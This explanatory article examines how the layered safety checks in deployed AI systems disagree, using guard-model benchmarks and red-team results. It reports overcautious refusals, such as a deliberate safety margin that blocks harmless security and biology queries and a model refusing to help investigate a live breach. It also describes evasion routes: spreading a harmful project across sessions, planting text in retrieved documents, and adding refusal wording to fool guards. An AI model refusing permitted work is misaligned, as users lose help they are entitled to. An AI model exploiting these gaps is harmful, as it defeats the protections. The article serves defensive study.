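# Disagreement between the safety checks in deployed AI systems, and how attackers exploit it

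## The checks a request passes through, and what it means for them to disagree

Companies that offer AI models to the public rarely rely on the model alone to refuse dangerous requests. They add other programs that each judge whether a request, a reply or a customer's account looks harmful. A check, or layer, is any component that makes such a judgement and can then block, pass, escalate or reroute what it has judged. Checks in the same system often disagree about the same request. Some of these disagreements help keep the system safe, but attackers can exploit others.

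Two of the largest developers publish lists of their safety layers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that sort text into permitted and forbidden), access controls, the model's own safety training, and offline monitoring (which looks for misuse after the fact). *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing its GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. OpenAI also runs access programs for vetted users, so the two companies describe largely the same layers, though they word them differently.

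### One request, seven checks

Suppose a user pastes in a program and writes "find the security flaws in this code". The user might be a programmer about to release the software, or someone planning to break into a company that runs it. The request and the most useful answer are the same in either case. Help that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes is called dual use.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and this one could belong to three of them. Fixing simple or already identified flaws counts as benign. Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find is low-risk dual use. Finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find is high-risk dual use, as is writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. The fourth category, prohibited use, covers things like ransomware. The right category for this request depends partly on how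 hard the flaws are to find, which nobody can know before looking for them.

In a typical 2026 system, a request first passes through account and access rules. These rules set permissions based on the identity behind the account, any verification the user has completed and any record of earlier trouble. They can deny access to a model altogether or change how strict the later checks will be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw is real. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a permission level for verified defenders. If OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of security work. OpenAI restricted permissive access further for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and planned at launch to offer reduced cybersecurity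 refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group, according to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The next check is an input classifier, which processes only the user's prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an openly available one. It is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and it returns a verdict and the relevant category of rule before the main model receives the prompt. The operator can use that verdict to allow the request, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. In the running example, the classifier's input is the code and one sentence of instruction, which can't be used to determine which flaws the main model will find.

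A router then uses the verdicts so far to decide which model will answer. In many systems, a flagged request falls back to a less capable model, so the user gets weaker help instead of a refusal. For example, when the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, block a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

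Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, had an experience very similar to the running example when Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026. He requested a rigorous security audit of a software project, which triggered the safeguards, and the system handed the job to Opus 4.8. IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails* reports that the weaker model still found several significant security issues. Anthropic has since changed the rule, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, states that the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for users at every access level, though its classifiers still block some harmless requests out of caution.

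If the request reaches the main model, it meets the model's trained refusal, a learned tendency to decline harmful requests. The model reads the whole conversation, including any claim by the user to be authorized to do the work. Its only verdict is its reply, which may be full help, partial help or a refusal. The general release of GPT-6 Astra will carry out a secure code review but refuses to produce a proof-of-concept exploit, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Trained refusals can be overcome by a jailbreak, a way of prompting a system to give help that its safeguards should block. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A false statement may also be enough. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepted claims of authorization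 that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

An activation probe may be running while the model works. This small classifier reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, instead of the text, and returns a score. In OpenAI's version, if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then either blocks the reply or resumes it. OpenAI must train new probes for each model because activation patterns differ between models, and it reserves this pause for higher-risk uses. SC Media describes a similar pairing in Fable 5, where a screen of internal activations runs first and a classifier second.

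The reply then goes to an output classifier, which reads only the reply, or to an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Either can withhold the text or cut it short. At OpenAI, a specially trained "safety reasoner" classifies replies using a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. For the code-review request, this is the first check that can read the model's description of the flaws, which is direct evidence of whether the answer lists routine mistakes or something an attacker would pay for.

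The last check is log review, which examines stored records, often across many conversations, to reach a judgement about the account. When an account crosses a set risk threshold, OpenAI escalates it to deeper automated review and in some cases to human reviewers, who can restrict, suspend or ban it. Anthropic also monitors use of its newest models across multiple requests, and Help Net Security reports that the company keeps most customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Log review covers more activity than any other check, but it cannot withdraw an answer the user already has.

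### Why every verdict is a guess

Each of these checks infers the user's intent from whatever part of the evidence it receives. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk security work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and neither fact appears in the code. Biology has the same problem. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated malicious users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research like this.

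A miss is a harmful request or reply that a check passes, and a false refusal is a harmless request that a check or the model declines. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, up to a point. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs every harmful subcategory in its training data with harmless examples on the same topic and in the same vocabulary, changing only the intent or framing. Across seven public benchmarks, its smaller model still missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

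Some developers openly prefer one kind of error to the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By November it had reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust.

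Two checks that use different evidence and thresholds will sometimes disagree, even when both are well made. If they never disagreed, that would be worrying, because the second check would be redundant.

### The four possible outcomes

For any two checks and any one request there are four outcomes: both block, only the first blocks, only the second blocks, or neither does. An early experiment makes it possible to put rough numbers on them. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first with no classifiers and then with classifiers on both its input and its output. The unguarded model gave way to 86% of the prompts, the guarded system to 4.4%. If the classifiers count as one check and the trained refusal as the other, and if the model refuses the same prompts in both runs, the 10,000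 attacks divide like this:

| | Classifiers block | Classifiers pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses** (about 1,400 in all) | Both block | Only the model blocks |
| **Model complies** (about 8,600 in all) | Only the classifiers block: about 8,160 | Neither blocks: about 440 |

The two published rates are not enough to work out how the 1,400 refusals divide between the upper cells. In the lower row, the checks disagreed on about 8,160 prompts. The model was wrong on these, but no harm followed because the classifiers could block a request by themselves. This is protective disagreement: when any single check can stop a request, an attacker has to get past all of them.

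This arrangement can also block legitimate users, since one mistaken verdict is enough to stop a request, but the effect can be small. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%. An earlier prototype refused far too many harmless questions to be practical.

### When disagreement becomes a hole

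The protection depends on every check running, having enough information to reach the right verdict, and being able to act on it in time. When one of these conditions fails, attackers can exploit the disagreement between checks to get a harmful request through, even though the system contains a good check against it.

Sometimes a request never reaches the check that would have blocked it. OpenAI's safety reasoner examines only the material that a faster topic classifier has flagged, an arrangement known as a cascade. If the topic classifier labels a search for security flaws as ordinary debugging, the reasoner never examines it. In other cases one check overrules another, as when a probe halts a reply and a second check allows it to resume. This is usually the desired result, because the second check exists to correct false alarms. But if the probe was right, the system resumes a reply it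 had correctly halted.

A check can also lack the context it needs. OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products, so that each step looks permissible by itself. A classifier that would block the whole project then passes each piece. This is one reason OpenAI now shows its monitors a longer history of activity by users it rates as high risk.

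A check may also act too late. OpenAI runs another monitor for a related problem, AI agents that act outside their user's instructions. It runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action, and the company acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. Log review is even more likely to come too late.

How much it matters that a check acts late depends on the harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI hypothesizes that one reply slipping past one layer is a lesser worry, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which blocks and bans can interrupt. This seems reasonable for laboratory work but less so for the code-review request, where an attacker may want only one previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a single output of that kind to raise the severity rating.

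### When all the checks agree and are wrong

The 440 prompts in the last cell of the table are a different kind of failure. They are joint misses, harmful requests that every check passed. Because no check flagged them, running the same checks in another order or giving one of them more authority would not have helped. The system could have caught them only with a better check or one that fails on different requests.

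The rate at which two checks both miss is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second check also lets through. In Anthropic's experiment, that is 86% times about 5.1%, or 4.4%. The second figure is the classifiers' miss rate on prompts that had already defeated the model, and their miss rate on harmful prompts in general could be quite different. If the same disguise works on both checks, the second figure rises toward 100% and the second check adds almost no protection. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards to reduce this risk, or in its words, to "decorrelate" them.

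Even a request that passed every check may not be a clear case of a joint miss. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported that they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then found that older and weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so it described the behavior as routine defensive work that had fallen inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Whether the original episode was a joint miss depends on whether finding those flaws was harmful, and the government's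 first reaction and Anthropic's later analysis are hard to reconcile on that point.

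## Different rules and thresholds for what counts as harmful

The US government and Anthropic judged the same Fable 5 replies very differently in June 2026, and there was no agreed standard to settle the matter. Classifiers often disagree for the same reason. People choose each classifier's rules and threshold, so two well-made classifiers can both interpret a text correctly even though one flags it and the other doesn't.

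### Different lists of harms

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with NVIDIA, reproduces the instructions each guard model received, and these vary a good deal. One of NVIDIA's guards receives a list of 23 harms that includes profanity, plagiarism and "unauthorized advice". WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, receives no list and only has to label a request harmful or not, so its rules for what counts as harmful come entirely from its training data.

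Suppose a user asks for a love scene between two adults. NVIDIA's list includes a "Sexual" category with no stated exceptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its rules from the operator, and the policy Artificial Analysis wrote for it gives a very similar request as an example of safe text. An operator who ran one guard with NVIDIA's list and the other with this policy would probably see them disagree, even if both worked correctly.

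A guard can also miss a harm because its rules leave that harm out. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team, describes a family of guards whose policy covers "politically sensitive topics", meaning deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. The team tested guards on 1,412 Chinese prompts about such topics and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines recall (the share of harmful prompts the guard catches) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct):

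F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The largest Qwen guard scored 88.6 in its stricter setting, while seven guards from other developers scored between 5.7 and 48.3. Language explains only part of the gap, because the same seven scored between 49.2 and 87.2 on a Chinese translation of a general safety test.

The people who label training examples disagree too, even when the only question is whether a prompt is harmful. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset published with WildGuard. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of the prompts. Judged by the old labels, a classifier that reproduced the new ones would therefore be wrong on more than a quarter of these prompts. The researchers chose prompts that an earlier classifier had scored near the middle of its range,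 so annotators should disagree less on ordinary prompts.

### Benchmarks with conflicting answers

The Qwen Team found the same conflict in public benchmarks, the sets of labeled prompts and replies that researchers use to compare guards. Aegis follows a strict policy and OpenAI Moderation a permissive one. WildGuard scored 89.4 on Aegis but 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation, where it flagged too much. Google's ShieldGemma 9B scored 70.3 on Aegis and 82.1 on OpenAI Moderation, so which guard is better depends on which benchmark's labels you accept.

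The inconsistency was more pronounced for prompts than for replies. The team hypothesizes that benchmark designers view risk differently. Some let borderline prompts through and trust the main model to answer safely, while others want to stop them before they reach the model. In the running example, "find the security flaws in this code", a trusting designer would label the prompt safe and a cautious one might label it unsafe, though both might agree about the reply. If a developer trains an input classifier on the trusting designer's labels, the system needs a good check on replies, because the designer assumed that something later would catch what the classifier passes.

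Qwen responded by adding a middle label, "controversial", for text that may or may not be harmful depending on context or policy. To find examples, the team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with added safe examples and one with added unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was stricter. Each pair then labeled the half it had not trained on, and the team marked an example controversial if the two models disagreed.

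An operator can run the finished guard in a strict setting, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose one, which treats it as safe. On Aegis, the largest guard scored 91.4 in the strict setting and 76.0 in the loose one. On OpenAI Moderation, it scored higher in the loose setting, with 81.3 compared with 68.8. The setting mattered much less for replies, changing the score by less than two points on six of seven benchmarks.

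The guard's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better setting for each benchmark, which an operator can't do with live traffic. Either setting alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, the best competing guard. Being able to switch settings helps an operator who knows which policy to match, but it does not make the guard more accurate in general.

A newer comparison shows similar conflicts. Ferrao and colleagues ran six guards on five sets of prompts and obtained these F1 scores, converted here to a scale of 0 to 100:

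| Guard model | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 70.5 | 44.1 | 73.6 | 69.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 51.2 | 82.3 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.8 | 94.5 | 80.9 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 80.4 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 87.1 | 94.4 | 79.7 | 64.3 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
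| Nemotron Safety 4B | 85.2 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 80.9 |

Nemotron and gpt-oss-safeguard have almost identical averages, but gpt-oss-safeguard scores 9 points higher on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts with alarming words, and 9 points lower on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. ShieldGemma has the lowest score in the table on WildGuardTest and the highest on OpenAI Moderation. Even two guards with equal scores on every benchmark could disagree often, because they could err on different prompts.

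### Scores and thresholds

Classifiers that share a policy can still give different verdicts, because their developers accept different levels of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifier A's developer flags anything that scores above 0.50 and classifier B's developer flags anything above 0.20. If both classifiers give a prompt a score of 0.30, only B flags it.

| Request | A's score | A's verdict | B's score | B's verdict |
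|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a firewall does | 0.01 | Pass | 0.02 | Pass |
| Fix this known flaw | 0.05 | Pass | 0.06 | Pass |
| Find the security flaws in this code | 0.30 | Pass | 0.30 | Flag |
| Write an exploit for this flaw | 0.80 | Flag | 0.75 | Flag |
| Write ransomware | 0.98 | Flag | 0.97 | Flag |

A and B rank the five requests in the same order and give the code-review request the same score. They differ only in their thresholds. If the score is accurate, about 300 of every 1,000 requests that score 0.30 are harmful. A passes all 1,000, including the 300 harmful ones, while B flags them all and so refuses 700 harmless ones.

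Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.20 can both be reasonable. Let M be how bad a miss is, F how bad a false refusal is, and p the probability that a request is harmful. Flagging the request is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). A threshold of 0.50 therefore suits a developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad, while 0.20 suits one who considers a miss four times as bad as a false refusal.

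This arithmetic requires calibrated scores. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guards in 2024 in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They sorted each guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The lowest average gap was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor.

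The most common calibration problem was overconfidence. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, whether or not they were right that often. The problem was more apparent with jailbreaks. On one set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite a high F1 score of 92.8. Newer guards may be better calibrated, but an operator who sets two guards to the same threshold without checking has no reason to think they are equally strict.

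A change in traffic can also make a classifier's scores miscalibrated. If a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a prompt is harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. In a product where only 7% of prompts are harmful, roughly the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, the same score means a 23% chance, or odds of about 0.3 to 1, if the prompts are otherwise similar.

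### Fable 5's four categories and its safety margin

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 combine a detailed policy with deliberately cautious thresholds. The policy that Anthropic published after the June suspension sorts requests like this:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, data theft, evading antivirus software | Block |
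| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
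| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from false alarms in the margin |

Anthropic prohibits some techniques that defenders also use regularly, such as evading detection tools, because attackers gain far more from the help. It also classifies taking malware apart to understand it as benign but prohibits debugging malware, although the two tasks are closely related. An analyst who needs to get a broken sample running to study it could fit either description.

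The code-review request could fall into three of these categories, but it best fits low-risk dual use because most programs contain flaws that other tools could find. It therefore falls largely within Fable 5's safety margin, which covers requests that Anthropic often blocks even though it does not consider them highly concerning.

The boundaries between categories move even when nobody rewrites the policy. When a rival company releases a model that can find harder flaws, some high-risk requests become low-risk, but a classifier trained before the release will still apply the old boundary. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that year would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

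Anthropic expected the margin to frustrate users but accepted the false refusals so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards for those queries would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because many of them unlock only a narrow behavior. If that behavior lies inside the margin, the attacker gains something that was probably harmless.

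Users immediately noticed that the safeguards caught harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, although the same question soon received a normal answer. These switches also affected measurements of the model's ability. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may also have been harder.

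A more serious complaint from security professionals is that refusals slow defenders down during live attacks, while attackers can choose open models with fewer restrictions. Bianco (2026) makes this argument in *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's security research group Talos. The main example is a July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to an open model delayed the response.

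Bianco does not name the model that refused or estimate how often this happens, so the essay shows that the problem is real but not how large it is. The example is still awkward for developers because incident response is on Anthropic's own benign list, so a similar refusal by Fable 5's classifiers would be a mistake under the company's rules as well as an inconvenience.

Anthropic changed the rules and the safety margin with Fable 5.1 in September. The code-review request became acceptable at every access level, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the safeguards still redirect penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. The system card adds that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin around the new boundary because the new model was better at cybersecurity.

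Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Anthropic attributes part of this drop to now permitting searches for flaws, so the figure overstates how much the classifiers improved at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Updating one safety check before another can also make them disagree. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The announcement describes no matching change to the refusals trained into Fable 5 itself.

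The new classifier also reached customers at different times. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists August 6 as the date for the company's own apps and platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. Until they did, the same question about a lab result could pass on one service and trigger the safeguards on another running the same model.

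### Classifiers that state the user's intent

Clear rules don't help much if a classifier misjudges what the user wants, so Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers to describe the user's intent in a sentence before giving a verdict. They tried several ways of training on the descriptions their annotators had written for the 1,275 difficult prompts.

The simplest method was to fine-tune an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the descriptions and labels together. This raised its average F1 on the five benchmarks from 74.9 to 79.2. The most successful method was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The classifier received no reward for a wrong label, and a larger reward for a correct one when its description of the intent matched the human one. It averaged an F1 of 83.6, ahead of all six guards in the earlier comparison and of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4,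 which scored 81.5.

Only part of that gain comes from rewarding accurate descriptions. A control version that also had to state the intent, but was rewarded only for the label and format, reached 81.8. The extra reward raised scores on XSTest and ToxicChat by more than 5 points each, but lowered them slightly on WildGuardTest and by 2.5 points on Aegis 2.0. Since XSTest is designed to expose false refusals, the method may help more with those than with disguised attacks.

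Another method trained the classifier to prefer the human description over a plausible but wrong one. Its best run averaged 81.2, but its average across ten versions of the training data was 79.5, barely better than simple fine-tuning.

The researchers also examined 518 mistakes made by a fine-tuned classifier. When it missed a harmful prompt, its description of the user's intent often repeated the prompt's cover story. For about 70% of the mistakes, at least one of three more heavily trained versions got the answer right. All three got the rest wrong, including adversarially framed prompts, dual-use requests and harmless prompts with alarming words. Dual-use requests remain difficult because the same description of intent can fit both harmless and harmful users. In the running example, "The user wants to find the flaws in this code" is true of both the programmer and the intruder.

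In some false refusals, the classifier correctly described a harmless intent and then flagged the prompt anyway. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of contradiction in guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. A guard may identify a danger in its reasoning and then label the text safe, which the researchers call under-enforcement. Or it may explain why the text is acceptable and then label it unsafe, which they call over-enforcement. Both are disagreements within a single check, and an operator who logs only the verdicts will not see them.

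To fix this, Wang and colleagues first gave another model the safety policy, a text and the correct verdict, and had it write the reasoning that leads to the verdict. They discarded examples in which the reasoning misapplied the policy or did not support the verdict, then trained the guard on the rest. Next they located the parts of the guard's network that most influence its reasoning and its verdict. They then trained the guard further, keeping the relation between these two sets of parts close to the pattern found in consistent examples.

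Both kinds of contradiction became less common, but accuracy improved only a little. The larger ConsisGuard model had an average F1 of 81.6 on prompts and 81.7 on replies, compared with 80.8 and 81.2 for GuardReasoner 8B, an earlier guard that also writes out its reasoning. Most of the benefit came from the filtered examples. Leaving them out lowered the prompt score by 5.7 points, while leaving out the adjustment to the network lowered it by 0.5. A guard can apparently follow its own reasoning more faithfully and still be less accurate. A rival training method produced prompt verdicts that matched the reasoning and policy better than ConsisGuard's did, but its F1 on prompts was only 80.7.

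## Checks that see different parts of the same exchange

Two copies of the same guard, with the same policy and threshold, can still disagree whenever one of them reads something the other doesn't.

Suppose, with invented details, that a user asks an AI agent to "find the security flaws in this code", and the code runs a company's payment page. The reasonable verdict changes several times depending on what a check reads:

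| What the check reads | What that text shows | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | Someone wants a code review | Pass |
| The reply alone | A precise account of a serious flaw in a payment system | Flag |
| The prompt with the reply | The flaw is in code the user supplied for review | Pass |
| The whole conversation | The user later asks how to avoid appearing in the company's logs | Flag |
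| One step of the agent's work | The agent opens a public web page | Pass |
| All of the agent's steps | The agent has tried out the flaw on the company's live site | Flag |
| Several conversations | Last week the same account drafted a contract to test this company's security | Escalate |

The rules are the same in every row. More context sometimes makes the user look worse and sometimes better, so a check that reads less can be either more lenient or stricter than one that reads more.

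### The prompt, with and without retrieved documents

Even "the prompt" can mean two different texts. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A guard checks only the question if it runs before the search, but also checks the passages if it runs afterward.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured how often retrieved passages change a guard's verdict. They gave 6,795 harmful questions to three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which they prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged every question twice, once by itself and once with the five most relevant passages from English Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average. The rate for individual guards ranged from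 3% to 24%, and Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, was the least stable. Most of the changes were from blocking a question to passing it, so the share of harmful questions that passed rose by about 7 percentage points.

The researchers then had the guards judge each of about 54,000 replies from eight models twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its documents. Adding the documents changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases. Nobody had labeled these replies, so some changes may have corrected mistakes, but when a guard gives two different verdicts on the same reply, one must be wrong.

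A single passage caused most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though when the guards were checking replies, four of the five were affected slightly less often by random passages than by relevant ones. Even on harmless questions designed to sound alarming, input verdicts changed about 14% of the time. The extra text seems to interfere with the guards' classifications, which can cause both missed harmful content and false refusals.

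A guard that is stable when checking questions may not be stable when checking replies. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable of the five on questions and the least stable on replies. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on questions but the most stable Llama Guard on replies. An operator who tests a guard only on prompts therefore learns little about how it will behave when checking replies.

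She and her colleagues tried two simple repairs. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes for three guards on questions and for all five on replies, but only slightly. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced its rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on replies. Operators could avoid part of the problem by running the guard on the question before the search. They would still need to check the documents, because attackers can plant harmful text in a collection the system searches.

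### The reply, with and without the prompt

In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, neither the input classifier nor the output classifier checked the prompt and the reply together. Attackers found ways to make the prompt and the reply look harmless on their own, even though the two together were clearly harmful.

In January 2026 Anthropic described an exchange classifier to replace the pair. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, still using the prompt as context. Without any special training, Anthropic took the kind of classifier it already used on prompts and ran it on replies as well, with the same rules.

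Anthropic compared the two systems by paying outside testers, known as red-teamers, to attack them. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Both systems used thresholds at which they would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

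| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find one of those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Computing cost | 100% | 150% |
| Live traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

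Anthropic wrote in its public summary that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The observed rates did differ by that much, but 15 vulnerabilities are too few to be confident about it. If the two systems had been equally weak, the exchange classifier would have had three or four of the 15 on average, given its share of the queries, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of the older system's rate to twice that rate.

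Even this interval assumes that queries are independent attempts, which is unrealistic because one tester may send thousands while refining a single idea.

The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Anthropic doesn't expect this to matter much, because its earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A more serious complication is that the old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, which is also why the new system uses 50% more compute. Some of the improvement may have come from using a more capable model to read the replies, rather than from giving it access to the prompts.

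There are still good reasons to think the extra context helped. A later cascade of exchange classifiers had almost the same rate, with five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. If the harm is only apparent from the prompt and reply together, a classifier that reads only one of them can't detect it reliably at any threshold.

### Replies that sound like refusals

A guard that reads both sides of an exchange can still misjudge it by relying on the wrong part of the text. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that many guards treat refusal wording as evidence that a reply is harmless, even when the rest of the reply is harmful.

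The likely cause is the way developers build training data. They need both harmless and harmful replies to dangerous prompts, and they often get the harmless ones from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without it, which tend to comply. In WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard model, 10,651 replies to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the dataset behind GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on this data can get nearly all of these examples right by recognizing refusals, without learning to judge what else a reply contains.

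To measure the effect, the researchers added standard refusal wording to replies that people had labeled harmful and left everything else unchanged. They tried three phrases on each reply and counted a failure if at least one of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals. With the added text at the start of the reply, these were the results on 282 harmful replies from WildGuard's test set:

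| Guard model | Failures with refusal wording | Failures with other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Safety 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The two Nemotron guards were trained on data derived from Aegis 2.0, whose developers added 5,200 harmless replies that do more than refuse, such as by explaining the danger or offering a safer alternative. This supports the explanation about training data but doesn't prove it, since the guards differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't published the makeup of their training data, showed the same weakness to varying degrees. In most comparisons within a family, the smaller guard was more vulnerable.

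Some of these guards also judge separately whether a reply is a refusal, and the two verdicts didn't always change together. When refusal wording made the largest Qwen guard tested change its verdict to harmless, the guard also changed its refusal verdict to "refusal" less than 19% of the time. The figure was about 66% for GuardReasoner 1B. Mistaking the whole reply for a refusal therefore doesn't fully explain why the guards changed their verdicts to harmless.

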